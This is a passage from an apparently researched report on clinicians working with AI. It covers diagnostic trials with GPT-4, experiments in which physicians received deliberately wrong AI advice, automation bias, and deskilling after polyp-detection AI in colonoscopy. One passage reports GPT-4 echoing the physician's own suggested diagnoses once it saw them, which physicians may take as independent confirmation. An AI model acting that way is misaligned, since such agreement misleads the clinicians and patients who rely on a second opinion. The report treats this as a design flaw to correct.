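| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

(The scores are medians for the earlier trial and averages for the later one.)

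Physicians scored higher with AI than without it in both orders, and neither score differed significantly from the AI's own. The researchers credit their design, since the standard version of GPT-4 had not helped physicians in the earlier trial. Their explanation is plausible, partly because everyone pasted the full case into the system, so its answer depended less on their skill at writing prompts. But physicians in this study also had more experience with such tools than those in the earlier trial. And the 75% baseline came from the first answers of physicians who saw the AI second, so some of that group's 7-point gain may have come from reviewing the case a second time.

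The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. The trial could reliably detect a gap of 10 points, but the observed gap was 3. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first did score 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, but this was one of several secondary comparisons. Seeing the advice first is also likely to look good in a test where the AI is usually right, because anyone who adopts its answer will usually be right too. The trial had no planted errors in the advice, so it provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

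Earlier evidence is mixed on whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies in which people who saw the AI's findings first made judgments too close to those findings. Bartlett and McCarley cite an experiment in which people relied on an aid about equally whether its answer came before or after the image.

Asking the physician first caused a different problem, because the physician's answer influenced the AI. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its prompt included the physician's answer. In a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answer.

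If the AI receives the physician's answer before finishing its own analysis, its agreement partly repeats that answer, but the physician may take it as confirmation. In terms of the formula, the AI's errors become correlated with the physician's, so its second opinion is less useful. Designers can easily avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and showing that analysis only after the physician has committed to a view.

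### What happens as the AI improves?

All these medical experiments used old systems. CheXpert dates from 2019, and physicians can now use language models several generations newer than GPT-4. The trials can't show how much better the newer models are at diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored about 90% on the six cases, so a perfect model could beat it by only about 10 percentage points.

The formula suggests that if an aid is right 99% of the time, adding an independent person who is right 77% of the time could raise accuracy to at most about 99.3%. That would prevent about 3 errors in every 1,000 cases, but the person would cancel the benefit by wrongly overriding a few more correct answers than an ideal pair would. A correlation of about 0.3 between the person's errors and the aid's would also eliminate it.

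People will still improve on the AI's predictions if they have useful information that it lacks. CheXpert couldn't process the clinical history that helped the radiologists, but newer systems can process notes as well as images. As hospitals give AI more of the patient's record, the physician's advantage will depend increasingly on what isn't recorded, such as how ill the patient looks or what they mention as they leave.

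## Physicians given deliberately wrong AI advice

The AI was usually right in the GPT-4 trials, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong. Several groups have studied this by planting mistakes in the AI's advice, or by choosing cases on which the system does badly, and observing how doctors and nurses respond.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to sound recommendations for all six cases.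 For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that appeared nowhere in the case. A physician who compared the recommendation with the notes could have caught the mistake.

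The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the first group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the other on those three cases, it averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice, 23 points below the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the cases with flawed advice fell by about 33 points.

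The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians would have done better without AI. Advice that was wrong half the time helped them a little if they would have scored 70% unaided, and hurt them if they would have scored 80%. Everyone took the course, so we also can't tell whether untrained physicians would have followed the errors more often. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 60 physicians, also included only people with AI training, so it doesn't show the effect of training either.

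### Do explanations expose a wrong answer?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure unaided performance. They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

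The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. A clinician who understood this could have concluded that the model was relying on age instead of the condition of the lungs. But two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

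The study's baseline allows a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without heat maps, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 points with the ordinary model and fell 11.3 with the biased one, so the losses outweigh the gains once the bias affects more than about a fifth of patients. If the bias affected a tenth of patients, average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, but those patients would be much worse off.

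*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) also found that explanations gave little protection. At Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each. The researchers chose the cases so that the algorithm did well on some and badly on others. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with its annotations pointing out relevant data, or with both.

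The researchers' essay *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse, consistently mistaking emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Annotating the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Participants gave the solid red bar showing the algorithm's prediction far more weight than anything else on the screen, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

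Working alone, the participants easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they no longer did once they saw its wrong predictions. Separate tests of the participants and the algorithm would have missed this, and a hospital might have expected each to cover for the other's mistakes. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experienced staff are better at resisting wrong predictions.

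An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They attribute this to the explanations being equally persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong. On average the explanations still raised accuracy by about 3 points, and they would have lowered it overall only if the AI had been wrong more than half the time.

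Practising doctors may cope better with wrong AI advice than students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This is hard to reconcile with Jabbour's results, but the tasks were different, and doctors may find a written argument easier to assess than a heat map.

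Citations ought to be easier still to check, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions unaided, looked at CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then answered again. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's mistakes.

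When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. These numbers are small, and the convincing sources may have appeared on questions where the physicians were already unsure.

Relying on the sources was still sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who checked found a supporting source, and on 65.8% when they didn't. Physicians also corrected more of their own mistakes when a source seemed to back CORA's right answer. Relying on sources usually helped them, but it misled them when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep the benefit without some of the harm.

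### Warning lights and first impressions

Since doctors can't always tell good advice from bad, another system could warn them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families.

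The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) across all cases, half of which came with wrong advice. If the signals had no effect when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But green signals may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice, or mistaken red ones may have led them to reject it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires separate scores for the two kinds of case. A hospital would need those scores because a signal that makes doctors suspicious of all advice also looks useful when half of the advice is wrong.

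Planted errors were probably also easier for the warning system to detect. When researchers write a mistake into ChatGPT's answer, there is no particular reason to expect other language models to make the same one. Models are more likely to share natural mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text. The light could then turn green beside a wrong answer, giving the physician another reason to believe it.

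Another possible safeguard, having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, doesn't reliably work. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became progressively less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and estimated whether a measure called TCP was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, abandoning a correct judgement in 38 and correcting a wrong one in 29. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good.

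The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate's denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often they made this error, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a faulty system after enough use, by seeing what happens to patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

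| | Useful drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
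| Correct rating for both kinds of patient | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians treated more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who compared recovery rates without accounting for treatment would have thought the AI was right. The labels also did harm, because about 5 more patients in every 30 failed to recover in the group that physicians treated less often.

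Physicians had no such excuse in the second experiment, because 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment. The ratings may partly reflect a misunderstanding, if some physicians reported the recovery rate of treated patients instead of comparing it with that of untreated patients. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the recovery rate of treated patients. Such a misunderstanding would explain why physicians thought a useless drug worked, but not the 20-point difference between the two labels.

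The setting was artificial because the physicians had no patient histories or symptoms, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Doing so is usually wise in a hospital, since a well-run trial is stronger evidence than one doctor's last 60 patients.

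### Would a colleague's mistake mislead them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, the Lahore physicians might have done just as badly with a mistaken note from a colleague, and the trial does not necessarily show a bias specific to machines.

The objection is only about why the scores fell. The Lahore physicians showed automation bias if the term means giving a system's output more weight than it deserves, even if they would have trusted a colleague equally. But the trial can't show automation bias in the sense of trusting a machine more than a person. Testing for that would require a control group that receives the same wrong advice, word for word, attributed to a human expert. A further group with no advice would show how much harm each version does.

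In the first of these comparisons, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some physicians thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, with no significant difference between the two supposed sources. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as readily.

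This is good evidence for the objection, though each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Physicians also varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 42% were wrong both times and 17% never were. No characteristic the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be misled.

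Other experiments suggest that labels can matter in either direction. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, found the reverse among 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors estimated the chance that a patient had a urinary tract infection, saw a test result and estimated again. Some thought the result came from an AI, and others thought it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%. The doctors with the AI changed their estimates 41% less than those with the dipstick, and about a third of them effectively ignored the AI.

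A negative result from such a test is more informative than a positive one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to 67%, while a negative result lowers it to 25%. Doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Because they used dipsticks routinely, unfamiliarity with the AI may explain their caution better than a dislike of machines.

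Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group with human labels. However, the same pattern of treatment and belief appeared in their earlier study of the general public, which did not describe the classification as an AI's. This supports the objection only weakly, because the two studies also had different kinds of participants.

None of these studies tested whether a language model's writing makes the problem worse. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no direct test. Gaube and colleagues changed the stated source of short pieces of advice, which can't show how physicians respond to a long, well-organised argument that a busy colleague wouldn't have time to write. Timing may also matter, because doctors usually consult a colleague after reviewing a case themselves, while software can offer a diagnosis before they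 have begun.

The answer affects which remedy a hospital should try. If physicians trust machines too much, the hospital can teach them how AI fails. If any confident suggestion misleads them, whether from a machine or a person, a general habit such as checking each claimed finding against the patient's notes would probably help more. That habit would have exposed the invented muscle test in the Lahore case, and it works equally well on a colleague's advice.

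### How often are current models wrong?

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong more often than a hospital should accept.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong or biased | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial, flawed-advice group | 50% | Planted |
| Warning-light trial | 50% | Planted |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 50% | Biased on purpose |
| Khanna and colleagues | 27% | Not chosen to match a clinic |
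| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Planted |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 12.5% | The system's own |

The simulated mammography AI was wrong on 30% of the cases in its main set. By comparison, Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, got 7.3% of multiple-choice dermatology questions wrong. It got 22.9% wrong on a harder test, which used open-ended questions from case reports published too late to be in its training data. Doctors tend to publish reports on unusual patients, so the second figure may be too high for everyday practice.

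Error rates also depend on the task. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study by Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, in which chatbots had particular trouble listing the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. The most recent models did better than older ones, and the researchers had turned off web search and reasoning, so the results probably understate what doctors can get from chatbots.

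The rough calculation for the Lahore trial suggests that each wrong recommendation lowers the score on a case by 23 points. At that rate, an AI that is wrong half the time would lower the average score by about 12 points, one that is wrong 23% of the time by about 5, and one that is wrong 7% of the time by less than 2. This assumes that physicians respond to each error in the same way however rare errors are, but the flight simulator experiments suggest that people check a machine less when it is steadily reliable. Planted errors may therefore understate the harm done by each piece of bad advice, even though they exaggerate how often physicians will meet it.

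Natural errors also differ from planted ones in where they fall. Researchers can plant a mistake in an easy case, where a physician working alone would have got the answer right and has a lot to lose. A model's own mistakes tend to come on questions that physicians find hard too. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to check this:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
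|---|---|---|
| Physicians right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

With CORA's advice, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When CORA was wrong, nearly half of their first answers were also wrong, so they had fewer right answers to change. Its advice still lowered their accuracy by 18 points in those cases, but raised it by 16 points in the far more numerous cases where it was right. At those rates, CORA would have had to be wrong in about 47% of decisions before it lowered overall accuracy. The equivalent figure for Jabbour's clinicians was only about 20%, mainly because the ordinary model improved their accuracy so little.

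None of these experiments took place in a working clinic or ward, where staff may be tired as well as busy. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warned that the time pressure of ordinary practice would probably make the errors worse. Researchers can hardly test that by giving doctors wrong advice about real patients, so they have to compare doctors who have an AI system with doctors who don't, and count the mistakes that occur naturally.

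## Colonoscopy: detection with the AI on and off

Researchers have made that comparison in colonoscopy on tens of thousands of patients. The endoscopist, the doctor doing the procedure, passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the lining on a screen. They are looking for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is one and whether to remove it.

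Sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has. When researchers examine the same patients twice, they find that the first examination missed about a quarter of the adenomas, according to a review cited in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026). Clinics instead track the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Each extra percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient develops bowel cancer before the next examination.

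### Does AI find the growths that matter?

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, by Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases to compare AI-assisted colonoscopy with endoscopists working without AI. Advanced growths are cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer, often because they are large.

| | With AI | Without AI |
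|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Advanced growths per colonoscopy | 0.16 | 0.15 |

(The paper gives the first figure as 44.7%, but its own counts come to 43.7%.)

In every 1,000 colonoscopies, AI helps endoscopists find an adenoma in about 70 more patients and an advanced growth in about 12 more. They also remove almost 200 more harmless polyps. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials and found a modest gain in detecting polyps of 5 mm or less and almost none for larger ones, though it rated the evidence as weak.

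Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 trials and estimated that AI raised the detection rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product. When they left out single-hospital trials, only one product still showed a clear benefit. AI also seems to add little where endoscopists already have high detection rates. In a trial of 1,399 people reported in the conference abstracts *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the detection rate was 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it, though the AI did help endoscopists find more serrated lesions, flat, pale growths that can also become cancerous. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain only among patients whose stool test had shown blood. The extra finds were mostly tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

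The evidence linking detection rates to cancer comes from comparing endoscopists. Those who find more adenomas probably look more carefully at everything, so they may also be less likely to miss a large, dangerous growth. Software that raises the detection rate by marking tiny growths may not prevent as much cancer. For this reason, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the trials, cites an ongoing study, ACCEPT, that should show whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths.

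### Does AI help a tired endoscopist more?

Because AI doesn't tire, it should be most useful at the end of a session. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined two randomised trials from a hospital in Wuhan, with a total of 1,780 colonoscopies. It compared procedures that ended in the last two hours of a morning or afternoon session with those that ended earlier. Some endoscopists had AI that marked polyps, and others had AI that warned them when they withdrew the camera too fast or let it slip past a stretch of bowel.

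| Adenoma detection rate | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| AI that marks polyps | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| AI that monitors the camera | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

Lu and colleagues combined the three AI groups, found almost no decline in detection (23.0% early and 22.1% late), and concluded that AI could eliminate the decline. But detection fell more in the group with only polyp marking than in the group without AI, although its drop could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Polyp marking raised late detection by about 9 points, to roughly the early level without AI. It raised early detection by about 12 points, so late detection with polyp marking was still lower than early detection with it. Both gains are probably overestimates, because the group without AI includes an earlier trial in which detection was lower.

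Monitoring the camera may have worked better because people rush towards the end of a session, and software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows. However, the researchers didn't measure fatigue, and they randomised the AI but not the appointment times. Late patients were also more likely to have come for diagnosis (37%, compared with 27% of early patients).

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found the reverse pattern. The AI helped endoscopists only in their first three procedures of the day, when they detected adenomas at a rate of 49.9% with it and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, the rates were 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. The researchers suspect alert fatigue, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

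Earlier studies disagree about whether detection falls during the day. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites a study of more than 100,000 colonoscopies in which afternoon procedures were slightly more likely to find advanced growths. Where detection does fall, better scheduling may help. Lu and colleagues cite research in which the decline disappeared when endoscopists worked three-hour shifts or had 45 minutes for each patient. A clinic that wants patients seen late in the day to get the care a rested endoscopist would give should compare AI with those changes. Current evidence gives little reason to assume that polyp marking alone will be enough.

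### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

All these studies concern what AI does while it is on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well endoscopists who regularly use AI perform when it is off. They were looking for deskilling, the loss of unaided skill that Bainbridge had predicted. The Polish researchers believed theirs was the first study to examine how deskilling affects the results of real medical work.

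Four centres in Poland installed polyp-marking AI in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial. The software was automatically on for some days and off for others. The study covered 19 endoscopists, who had almost 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was installed with three months afterwards, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while people got used to it.

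| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell at all four centres, by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost unchanged, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is mildly reassuring, but it is based on only about 90 advanced adenomas.

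Even with the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before the clinics installed it, although that difference could be due to chance. Across all procedures after installation, with and without AI, the rate was 24.0%. If AI caused the decline, these clinics would have had a higher overall detection rate without it.

### Could busier clinics explain the fall?

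The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres used the freed appointments to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, gave the number of colonoscopies as one reason to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

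If the extra work lowered detection by six points every day, and the AI recovered three of them when it was on, the figures in the table would be the same even if no one had lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that workload might have affected the result. They had no data on withdrawal times, which would have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying.

The mix of patients also changed. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for age and sex. That is a reasonable answer for age and sex, but a less convincing one for differences in why each patient had a colonoscopy, since the reason was unknown in more than a third of cases.

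The researchers defended the short study period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much on their own in a few months. But that argument makes it harder to believe that AI could erode decades of skill so quickly. A change in attention or effort seems more plausible. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

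Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12 points. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

A comparison group of similar clinics that took on extra patients without AI would have helped to separate these explanations. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

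### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, because the national registry records such polyps without waiting for laboratory results.

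| Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly. But this doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the experienced group's confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, a fall of five points. The measure also excludes the tiny polyps that account for most of AI's benefit and might be the first ones missed if vigilance fell.

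Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. AI also never improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may have had less reason to rely on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which clinics kept using AI and unaided detection held steady. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore one before-and-after study whose result has a serious alternative explanation, but the contrary findings aren't strong enough to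 dismiss the risk.

### A weaker check on the machine

Clinics keep an endoscopist in charge partly to catch what the AI misses. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas, the AI marks 85, and the endoscopist accepts every correct mark. An endoscopist who would find 75% of adenomas unaided might also find about 11 of the 15 unmarked ones, for a total of 96. If the endoscopist's unaided detection rate falls to 60%, the total falls to 94.

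With the AI on, the number of missed adenomas would rise from about 4 to 6, which the clinic would hardly notice. If the software then broke down, the endoscopist would find 60 adenomas instead of 75. The calculation assumes that people and software miss different adenomas. If they miss some of the same ones, the check would be even weaker.

Deskilling would also distort the comparison that people use to judge AI, because a mediocre system would look useful if doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen. A trial that began in these Polish clinics in early 2022 would have shown the AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the same doctors had managed 28.4% without it a few months earlier.

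Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the benefit of AI in some randomised trials, where endoscopists in the comparison group may also have been using AI with other patients. It can't explain every gain, because the inexperienced Norwegians did better with AI than they had before they ever used it.

### How could clinics preserve the skill?

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinics shouldn't abandon AI because of it. Endoscopists may simply be redirecting their attention, for instance from scanning each frame to exposing more of the bowel. They consider this shift safe only if endoscopists keep enough skill to work when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of results with and without it.

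The Polish clinics had the AI off for nearly half of their procedures. If the decline there was deskilling, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that endoscopists seldom learn which polyps they have missed. Practice on recorded videos with known polyps would give them that feedback, much as planted images do for airport screeners, and would not require withholding AI from patients. In the pooled trials, colonoscopies without AI detected an advanced growth in about 12 fewer patients per 1,000 than those with AI.

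Separate audits would reveal a decline but not prevent it, and they need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A large clinic can reach that number by pooling procedures from all its endoscopists, but few endoscopists could reach it alone. Testing an individual on recorded videos would be quicker.

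Budzyń and colleagues also mention cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they see the AI's answer. This is easier with a still image than with live video, where a polyp can leave the screen before the AI marks it.

Pedersen and colleagues would give AI mainly to trainees and early-career doctors, since those were the endoscopists it helped. This would keep experienced doctors in practice at finding polyps unaided, but it would expose those who have had the least time to develop that skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter on the Polish study, worry that trainees may learn to look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. They recommend AI-off sessions and formal competence tests during training. By contrast, in a small study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues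 (2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among those who had trained with AI.

No trial has yet shown that any of these proposals preserves unaided skill. A clinic that hasn't installed AI can still record its endoscopists' detection rates, withdrawal times and workload as a baseline, which it can't do once everyone has used the system for a year.

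## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: a trial of automatic error warnings

Endoscopists may lose some skill when they use software to detect polyps. But at a chain of clinics in Kenya, software that warns staff about possible mistakes may have improved their skills. Within three months, the staff were triggering fewer warnings.

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats everything from ear infections to heart disease, often without a doctor to consult. The AI Consult software checks the medical record as the officer fills it in. Two large studies of ordinary visits compared officers who had AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. The baseline was therefore officers in their normal working conditions, which is the natural choice where doctors are scarce. Neither study measured how tired the officers were.

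### How the warnings work

An officer enters the patient's complaint, examination notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment in separate fields. Each time the officer leaves a field, the software sends the record so far, without identifying details, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o's instructions summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of serious and minor errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

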